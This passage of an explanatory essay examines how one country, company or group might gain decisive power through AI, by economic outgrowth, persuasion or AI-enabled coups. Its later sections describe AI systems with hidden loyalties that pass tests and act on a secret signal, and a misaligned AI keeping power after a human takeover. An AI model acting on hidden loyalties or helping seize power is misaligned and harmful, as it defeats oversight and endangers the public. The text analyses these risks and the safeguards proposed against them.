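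Their model can show how confident a rival has to be. Say the rival loses V if the leader tramples it and c in a preventive war, with V greater than c, and believes with probability p that the leader is restrained. If it waits, its expected loss is (1 − p)V, so it prefers war when

(1 − p)V > c.

If V is 100 and c is 20, the rival waits only if it is at least 80% sure of the leader's restraint. If it sees only a 30% chance that the leader will ever have a decisive advantage, its expected loss from waiting falls to 0.3(1 − p)V, and it waits if it is at least one-third sure of that restraint. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Patell and Guest think reassurance is much easier when rivals doubt that world domination is possible at all.

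Making the promise believable is harder. A leader can accept a penalty m for breaking it, such as a ruined reputation. But an aggressive leader that would gain G by overpowering others keeps its word only if m is at least as large as G, and G might be enormous. Spending m in advance to show good faith works even less well. The money is already gone when an aggressive leader decides, so it compares G − m for breaking the promise with −m for keeping it, and m doesn't affect the choice. Such a leader would also gladly pay to avoid a war until it was ready.

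Intentions can change as well. A government that sincerely promised restraint might lose the next election, or might be more tempted to break its promise once victory was easy.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, give Congress more control over the decision to strike first, and reduce the secrecy around weapons that AI helped to design. They also describe more speculative schemes. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could destroy them if the United States broke its promise, or it might rely on "active shields", Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

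All these schemes require rivals to verify that the United States has no secret AI systems or weapons outside the agreement, which would mean intrusive inspections. An AI that could not attack anyone might still help invent a weapon. Chips held abroad deter a leader only if it can't seize or quickly replace them. Patell and Guest concede that reassurance would be very hard if rivals were certain both that a decisive advantage was coming and that the United States wanted to use it. But rivals that expect to catch up in a few years may need to trust the leader only until then.

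## Economic dominance without force

A country that could not defeat its rivals in war might still gain a decisive strategic advantage over them through economic growth. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He suggests that a country producing more than 99% of the world's output might gain this advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the argument speculative and his conclusions tentative.

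The nearest precedent is the Industrial Revolution. For centuries most economies grew at similarly slow rates, then the industrializing countries pulled away in what economists call the Great Divergence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, compares AI to that period and says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American AI dominance. But the Great Divergence did not give any one country control of the world. Other countries copied British methods, and within a few generations there were several industrial powers.

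### Growth that speeds up with size

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If both grow at the same rate, an American economy eight times the size of the British one will still be eight times the size a century later.

Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern if it automates physical as well as mental work. Today a country can't use its extra output to buy many more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output to pay for still more workers. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger.

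Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, one participant points out that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, through electricity, the chemical revolution and computers. The other replies that AI would be different if it could substitute for human labour, which none of those technologies did across the whole economy. Davidson's argument depends on that reply being right.

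He illustrates accelerating growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. An economy that follows this equation grows at the rate kY, so doubling its size doubles its growth rate. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, everyone else together has 40, k is 1/6000 and t is in years. The leader then grows at 1% a year at first and the others at about 0.7%.

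| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Little seems to change for half a century, and most of the change comes in the last ten years. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 100, so it can't describe the whole future. Real growth would eventually run into limits on energy and materials.

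With these numbers, the leader's output simplifies to 6000/(100 − t) and the others' to 6000/(150 − t). These are the same curve fifty years apart, so the others stay fifty years behind while the gap in output grows. Davidson gives a similar example. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3% a year. If output later doubles every two years and the lead is still 14 years, the leader's economy is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

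The argument therefore depends on the lag staying constant while growth speeds up. Kokotajlo once made a similar assumption about AI projects, but later concluded that a lead measured in time tends to shrink when everyone accelerates together.

### Trade and dependence on other countries

The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade. If they trade heavily, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If every country had AGI, the others could trade among themselves and grow as a single economy of 75. With the same k as before, their output would become infinite in year 80, while that of an isolated United States would not do so until year 240.

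Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Above that level, it could refuse to trade and still grow faster, or use the threat of refusing to demand terms that let its share keep rising.

He thinks the leader in AI might well pass 50% of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America now produces about one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere, so a similar rise would bring it to eight for every three, or roughly 70% of the total. China could also pass 50% if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge amount of new industry. The comparison with Britain is a bit generous, because Britain started from a very small share of world output and never produced close to half of it. Growing eightfold relative to everyone else is harder for a country that already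 produces a quarter of the world's output.

A group of countries could also reach the threshold together. Davidson's rough figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so this bloc would already qualify, but it would fall short if Japan left.

But no country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips depends on companies in many countries, including ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines no one else can match. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows.

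Davidson replies that the leader might accept this cost. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep the same share of world output and could still outgrow the others. If output was doubling every year or faster, the loss would not last long. The leader could also separate from the others gradually, so that its output never fell.

The example assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. Suppose instead that a leader with 60% of output loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose one-third of theirs. Out of an original 100 units, the leader then has 20 and the others about 27, so its share falls to 43%, below the 50% threshold. A country that plans to outgrow its trading partners therefore has to know which of them it can do without. Davidson's reply works better for gradual separation than for a sudden break.

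### Why the spread of technology matters most

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century partly by adopting existing technologies. In AI, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company published a graph of how performance improved with computing power. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also train their models on the output of any AI that a company sells access to, and can reverse-engineer chips and robots.

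Trade and dependence make it harder for a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but a large enough country might still do it. Copying is a bigger obstacle because it makes a country's growth less dependent on its size. A small economy that can use the leader's discoveries can grow faster than the equation implies.

The leader could try to stop the copying, but its own companies would work against it. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing German workers on how to build robots in existing German factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have a strong incentive to make deals like this. If several companies competed for these deals, most of the profit might go to the German firms. The first robots built in Germany would then build more there.

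To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many sales that made America richer. Companies would resist, and many Americans would object to excluding friendly democracies. Davidson sees two situations in which a government might impose such bans anyway. A small group might seize power in a coup, use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, and block any trade that helped others catch up. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls on AI chips and try to outgrow authoritarian countries together. He thinks the second is more likely, and that a bloc led by China could do the same.

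Early evidence on who uses AI is mixed. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) measured use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, relative to each country's population. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, Canada 2.9 times, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. The report warns that this pattern could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. But Singapore ranks near the top even though it didn't build the model, which suggests that wealthy countries can adopt a leader's AI quickly. The data cover only one company's product, and using an AI is much easier than learning to make one.

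A follower that steadily copies the leader might still not catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI race between two countries in which the follower progresses through its own research and by copying, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If the leader's research adds 10 more units of capability a month than the follower's, and copying closes 5% of the gap, the gap settles at 10/0.05 = 200 units, where copying offsets the leader's extra progress. If the leader's monthly advantage doubles to 20 units, the gap grows towards 400. A leader whose research keeps accelerating can therefore pull further ahead even though nothing stops the follower from copying.

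Copying might speed up too, depending largely on whether followers have strong AI of their own. If human engineers need three months to understand a new product, and the leader's technology is advancing at 100 times today's pace, the product will be as outdated when they finish as a 25-year-old product is today. If the followers have AI that is nearly as good as the leader's, they should be able to copy at close to the leader's speed. Davidson's conclusion is tentative mainly because he is unsure how quickly technology will spread after AGI and how hard that spread would be to stop.

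### The precedent for later breakaways

Davidson's remaining objection is that a group that succeeds could later split in the same way. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

He suggests several ways a bloc might still form. People sometimes take the risk, as coup plotters do when they break laws they may later want others to respect. The members might use AI to make promises they can't break. They might also share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that no smaller group within the bloc could use as a reason to exclude the others. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop any part of it from leaving. He finds the last two the most persuasive.

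The reply about government does not work for an alliance, the form Davidson considers most likely. America's allies would have to trust it not to cut them off once they had helped it outgrow China. A shared belief in democracy might reassure them, but that belief would have to last while the reward for breaking the alliance kept growing.

### Resources in space

Davidson argues that a country could outgrow the rest of the world by taking resources that no one owns yet, especially solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so using all of the sun's energy could multiply output about a billion times if raw materials were not a bottleneck. Each country's earlier share of the Earth's economy would then hardly matter.

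Claiming resources in space would make a country dominant only if it could take more than its existing share of world output. If a country with 60% of world output got 60% of the solar system, its relative position would not change. Other countries would have good reason to stop it from taking more. Davidson thinks it is plausible, though far from clear, that whoever arrived first could take nearly everything. The leader might also persuade other countries to let it go ahead by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

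He is more confident that space could make an existing lead permanent. Technology presumably has some ultimate limit, and once the leader reaches it, the followers can catch up. In the example with 60 and 40 units of output, the others are on the same path as the leader, fifty years behind. But suppose the leader has 90% of world output for a while and uses that time to claim 90% of the solar system. When the others have equally good technology, they will have only a tenth of the solar system's energy. The leader would keep this advantage only as long as it could keep others out by force or they accepted its claim.

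### Could one company do it?

Davidson also considers whether a single AI company could outgrow the world, and finds this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, and then keep its lead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging competitors. As AI came to do nearly all of the world's mental work, the company would control almost all of that work.

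The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. The existing stock is worth about $400 trillion, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build machines that built more machines before anyone else caught up in AI. In Davidson's example, it has $1 trillion of capital and nine months left. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, more than everyone else has.

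The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If capital doubled every two months, the company would have only about $23 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, and the rest of the world would also be growing. For this reason, he originally thought the company probably wouldn't become dominant. He later added that the scenario is more plausible because the relevant doubling time is the one after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when it would be much more capable.

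A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, whereas a government has to control thousands of competing firms. But the company would operate inside a state that could tax it, break it up or take it over, and Davidson expects the government to see the company's growing industrial power as a threat to national security.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

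Davidson's equation describes what would follow if growth accelerated. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, the economist Sytsma (2026) examines when a lead in AI would grow and when it would fade. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which economic feedback keeps widening an initial lead until the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter.

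His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks several gaps between them:

- The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use it.
- The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy they have to run it.
- Where investment responds slowly, the model also tracks a gap in ordinary capital.

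These gaps together determine the income gap. The model measures each as a logarithm, so zero means the two economies are equal and 4.6 means the leader is ahead by a factor of 100.

When there is plenty of hardware, the leader's early advantages have ended and investment responds quickly, the model comes down to two equations. In slightly simplified notation, with x for the technology gap and z for the deployment gap, they are

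dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + bz.

The numbers a and b describe what each gap does by itself. A negative a means that the technology gap shrinks as knowledge spreads, and a positive a means that better AI helps the leader to improve its AI even faster, as in an intelligence explosion. β measures how much developers learn from having their AI in wide use, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. The two economies converge if

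a + b < 0 and ab > βρ.

Suppose each gap would shrink on its own at 20% a year, so a = b = −0.2 and ab = 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than ab, and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than ab, and the lead grows even though knowledge spreads just as quickly as before. Sytsma calls this feedback between learning and use a "development flywheel".

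If hardware is scarce, the follower might seem safer, because the leader can't use its AI more widely until it has more chips. But the leader can spend its extra income on chips, which lets it run more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. When investment responds quickly, this loop makes the lead grow if

βμ > a(c + μ),

where c describes what the hardware gap does by itself and μ how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware. Take β = 0.5, a = −0.1 and c = −0.2. With μ = 0.01, the left side is 0.005 and the right side 0.019, so the lead fades. With μ = 0.05, they are 0.025 and 0.015, and it grows. In Sytsma's scaling this is the difference between putting roughly 1% and 5% of national output into AI infrastructure. Current spending is a few tenths of a percent of world output, and his upper limit of 10% represents a wartime effort.

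When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but does not determine whether the lead grows or fades. In this model, an intelligence explosion is enough to produce a decisive economic advantage, but either of the other loops can also produce one.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each simulation gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and followed both economies for 20 years. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome for the shortest and longest head starts.

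| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In runs where the lead grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years, so many of these "decisive" advantages would not seem very decisive to people at the time.

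The high percentages in the last column depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew a, the technology gap's feedback on itself, uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and in this model a positive value is enough to make the lead grow, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs contained an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for two. About 78% of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without one.

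The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a guess. Sytsma took estimates of how much automated research might speed up software progress, then assumed that half of this progress would matter for the economy and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after others had copied what they could. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2. The simulations are useful for comparing the loops, but not for estimating how likely economic dominance is.

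*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the American and Chinese economies, shows how much such results can change with the assumptions. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead as long as AI assists human workers, but China has more potential to catch up once AI becomes an independent producer, because its AI agents are rapidly growing in number and capability.

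### How much a follower could do

Sytsma then tested two responses the follower could make once the leader's income is five times its own. One, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each response prevented a gap that would otherwise have reached 100-fold within 20 years.

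| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Denial works well against the slower loops because it weakens several of their links at once. It does little against an intelligence explosion, since the leader's AI keeps improving itself even with fewer chips and customers. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the large difference between the columns.

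Acting earlier helps the follower. In an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, about twice the rate when it acted at a fivefold gap. Without an explosion, timing mattered less for strong denial. Sytsma warns that a follower who waits for proof that a decisive advantage is forming may be too late to respond.

However, a follower may not have these tools. Denial resembles American export controls, which the country that is ahead uses against its rival. To use denial against the leader, a follower would have to control something the leader needs and can't quickly replace. By the time the leader is five times as rich, it will also have more money to build a substitute or pay other suppliers.

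### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human workers in every task. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, though the size and timing of the gap could change. He also assumes that the strength of each feedback stays constant. If copying became easier as the gap grew, the lead might level off at a very large but finite size.

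The model includes trade between the two economies only indirectly, through the rates at which gaps shrink, so it can't represent Davidson's German factories or his 50% threshold. It also leaves out new alliances, changes in government policy during the race and any use of force.

The most important omission for singleton scenarios is alignment failure, since Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend and stay under human control. If they don't, the leading country may not control its own wealth. A misaligned AI that ran most of the leader's factories could benefit from every one of these loops, and the country's people might be no more able to stop it than the follower was.

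### From wealth to control

An economy can fall far behind the leader without being ruled by it. In the example with starting outputs of 60 and 40, the others' share falls from 40% to 2% by year 99, but their output almost triples, from 40 to 118. Their people could be much richer than before, and nothing in the growth equations gives the leader power over them. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce anyone, and that whether it leads to political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and what the leader chooses to do.

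The leader could spend its wealth on weapons. If its economy were 100 times the size of a rival's, 1% of its output would equal everything the rival produced. That budget might eventually pay for the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale thinks could defeat a nuclear deterrent. The leader would then be relying on force, and its earlier peaceful growth would have served mainly to fund the weapons.

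The leader could gain power more directly if other countries depended on its AI to run their hospitals, banks and power grids, because it could threaten to switch the service off. This would be hard power in Nye's sense. The threat works only if the customers have no tolerable substitute. A country with older AI of its own might lose half its income and still refuse to give in. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, and decades of sanctions have not made it give up its nuclear weapons.

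The leader could also buy foreign land, companies and mines. But ownership depends on the laws of the country where the property is, and a government that felt threatened could tax these assets heavily or seize them. To keep them, the leader would need either soldiers or a government willing to protect its property. Its wealth could help it win that protection, by paying officials or by making the arrangement so profitable that voters wanted it to continue. Many countries would probably accept, but a singleton would also need control over the countries that would rather be poor than obey, a few of which have nuclear weapons.

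## Soft power: persuasion, political influence and the cooperation rulers need

Even a ruler with overwhelming weapons and wealth needs other people to use them. Soldiers have to fire when ordered, officials have to collect taxes and enforce laws, and most of the public has to keep working and obeying. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume pointed out that a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards by their opinions. The tyrant could threaten some guards only if others were willing to carry out the threat.

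In August 1991, for example, the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in the centre of Moscow, but special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Refusal often takes quieter forms. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli, Tom Davidson points out that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Officials who doubted that a president's order was legal would probably question it and carry it out slowly. This spreads power, because no leader can count on every order having its intended effect. In Nye's terms, a ruler's hard power over the public depends on soft power over at least some of the people who exercise it.

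AI could help a ruler, or someone seeking power, win cooperation by persuading people or by giving advice. It could also replace the people who might refuse to cooperate, so that hard power would depend much less on soft power.

### How persuasive AI is

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in a real election. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants and took place before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points.

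In a larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate.

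*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a policy proposal for Britain from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of people did.

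| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

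The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

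The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### From a changed opinion to lasting control

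Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, and 2,782 people re-rated the policies five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

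An effect of 1.9 points is still impressive for a single short conversation, and AI could hold such conversations on a huge scale. Human canvassers would need almost 12 million hours to spend 14 minutes with each of 50 million people, roughly the British electorate. That is about 7,000 people working full time for a year. An AI with enough computers could do it in days, but only if people agreed to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants. They also note that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so access to an audience may matter more than skill.

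If both sides in an election had equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out. The companies that supply the AI would still have influence, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A supplier with no close competitor could favour one side, and the other side would have no comparable AI to use instead.

Lasting political control is much harder to achieve than a change of opinion. Someone who changes their mind about a policy in a survey gives up nothing, and a £1 donation costs very little. An illegitimate ruler needs people to keep obeying for years, even when obeying harms them and others are urging them to stop. Winning an election is not enough, because it gives the winner limited powers for a limited term and leaves the courts and opposition parties in place.

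The experiments make it plausible that AI could help a party win a close election, but they are very weak evidence that AI could persuade an army to accept a dictator. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than today's models, but it could not become so just by writing more, because people can only read so fast. It would need some other advantage, such as a much better understanding of the person it was talking to.

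### Advice for someone who wants power

A politician with an excellent adviser might need to persuade far fewer people. An AI adviser could look for loopholes in a constitution, suggest which judges or generals to replace first, and predict how each opponent would react. No experiment has measured how much this would help. A plan would still depend on information the AI might lack, such as whether a particular general would stay loyal, and on people willing to carry it out. The advantage would also be smaller if opponents had equally good advice.

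Leaders may rely more on AI advice if events speed up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political changes of the past century compressed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A leader would then have little time to check an AI's advice, so anyone who had secretly shaped the AI's goals could greatly influence the decision.

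In Gultasli's interview, Davidson describes a related danger, that a democracy unable to keep up with events might hand its decisions to one trusted leader who could act quickly. Power would then become concentrated by consent, without a coup. Davidson would rather use AI to speed up democratic decisions. For example, AI systems representing two governments might explore thousands of possible arms agreements and propose one within a day, leaving the final decision to human leaders. This would keep power divided, as long as each AI faithfully represented its own side.

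### Replacing the people who could refuse

A ruler who relies on persuasion and advice, however good, still needs other people. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 soldiers, officials and technicians, and each has a 1% chance of stopping it, perhaps by exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody stops it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient AI systems replace all but 20 of these people, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

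In practice, soldiers do not decide independently whether to obey. They are more likely to do what they see other soldiers do. But a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to keep secret and to carry out. AI could make hard power less dependent on soft power by letting plotters use weapons without the consent of the people who used to operate them, even if the weapons are no more powerful than before.

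Governments also need the public to work and pay taxes, so a general strike can bring down a government. *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar's summary of an introduction she wrote for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argues that automation could reduce the value of human labour and empower small groups with large AI workforces. A strike would have much less effect if AI and robots already did most of the work. People could also lose this influence gradually, without anyone seizing power.

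Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways to seize power with AI in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). The table pairs each with the proposed safeguard most directly relevant to it.

| Method | Who could use it | How it helps them | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader | A head of government or military commander | It replaces people who might refuse | Rules for how governments use AI, and for what AI systems may help anyone do |
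| Hidden loyalties | Someone inside an AI project | Others put the AI in important positions without knowing whom it serves | Audits of AI systems, and buying critical systems from several independent developers |
| Exclusive access to the strongest systems | Senior people in an AI project or government | No one else can match their planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design | Government oversight of AI projects, and sharing the strongest systems with several institutions |

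A leader can build much of a loyal AI workforce openly and call it a way to save money. According to Gultasli, Davidson thinks developers could program AI for "complete obedience", which no human organization has ever achieved. Software will probably be able to replace analysts, censors and prosecutors before robots can replace infantry, so a leader might still need human soldiers for some time. But those soldiers would have fewer allies inside the government if they refused an order.

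Someone without political office could seize power using AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. In an example from *AI-enabled coups*, military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for the person who secretly controls them. Ordinary testing might miss the hidden loyalty, because the robots could behave normally until they received a signal that only the plotter knew. An AI with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to any successors it helped design.

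Exclusive access might arise without a plot, since companies have reasons to keep their best systems for their own research. Companies or governments may also restrict a system because it is dangerous. In Gultasli's interview, Davidson gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic reportedly did not release widely because it was so good at hacking. In either case, perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people would control the most powerful technology in the world, which could put them in a position to seize power.

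### A human singleton

Any of these methods could produce a singleton controlled by a person or a small group instead of an AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI. The difference matters for alignment because an AI might do exactly what its operator wants and help that operator rule everyone else. Making AI systems more obedient would reduce the risk that they take power for themselves but could make a human takeover easier.

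A human takeover could also turn into an AI takeover. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI might then keep the power. Someone who had dismissed every official able to resist an order would also have lost many of the people who could notice that the AI had stopped obeying.

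### Could the safeguards hold?

Developers could try to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the resistance lost when AI replaces people. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so a reliable refusal could stop an entire AI workforce at once. But anyone who managed to remove the refusal from that model would remove it from every copy.

The risk that someone plotting a coup could corrupt a developer's systems is a good reason to buy from several developers. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of corrupting any one developer's systems. If a coup requires the systems of three developers, and the chances are independent, the plotter has a 0.1% chance of corrupting them all. The benefit disappears if one developer's systems are enough for a coup. If an army bought all its drones from one company and its office software from two others, a plotter might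 need to corrupt only the drones.

Sharing the strongest systems makes exclusive access less likely but gives more people a chance to misuse them. Selected institutions, such as legislatures, courts and independent auditors, could have access without a general release and use the systems to examine what the government or the developer was doing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single government controls them all.

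80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove any of these safeguards that become inconvenient. Audits are therefore more likely to stop an engineer than a president who can dismiss the auditors. A safeguard protects better against a president if removing it requires several independent bodies to agree, and it has to be in place while those bodies can still refuse.

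### Is political influence too slow?

The main objection to political takeover as a route to a singleton is that it would take too long. Political influence builds over years, through careers, parties and elections, while the leading AI project may be only months ahead. A company or AI system that had to win political power before it could restrict its competitors would probably lose its lead first. For example, if a six-month lead began at a random point in the four-year US presidential cycle, there would be a one-in-eight chance of an election falling within it, and the winner would not take office until more than two months after the election.

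This is a strong objection to takeover by an outsider. Bribery and blackmail could be faster than an election, but they depend on secrecy and on people who may change their minds. A quick and lasting change in public opinion also seems unlikely, because the effects in the persuasion experiments faded.

The objection is much weaker when a group is already in office, because it has spent the years needed to get there. Hitler took more than a decade to make the Nazi party the largest in Germany. But after he became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he obtained a law within two months that let his government legislate without parliament, and he banned every other party within six months. Many politicians, police and officials helped him, and AI might make some of these people unnecessary. One case can't show how often this would work, and other leaders have tried to overturn their constitutions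 and failed.

A government may also be able to lengthen an AI lead. Suppose the best AI company is two months ahead of another company in the same country and eight months ahead of any foreign competitor. If the government took control of both domestic companies, its lead would be eight months. It would also have both companies' computing power and staff, though some of the staff might leave.

Slow institutions could even help a leader who is already in power. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that faster technological progress is like slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. If technology advanced ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of progress at today's rate, and a one-year court case would contain ten. Davidson notes that the US Congress has already struggled to pass meaningful AI regulation.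 A president might have an AI workforce in place before the courts decided whether it was legal.

A leader in office would still face serious obstacles. Someone would have to build the loyal AI systems, and the leader would have to put them in place while human officials could still object. The leader would be most vulnerable partway through, when the plan had become obvious but still needed many people's cooperation. A leader who replaced staff gradually, to save money, might meet little resistance at this stage.

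Success would give the leader control of only one country, which would not be enough for a singleton unless that country's lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Davidson thinks the United States might come to control most of the world's strongest AI systems. If it did, someone who took full control of the American government would also control those systems, without needing the consent of the legislators, soldiers and voters who might have refused to use them against the rest of the world.

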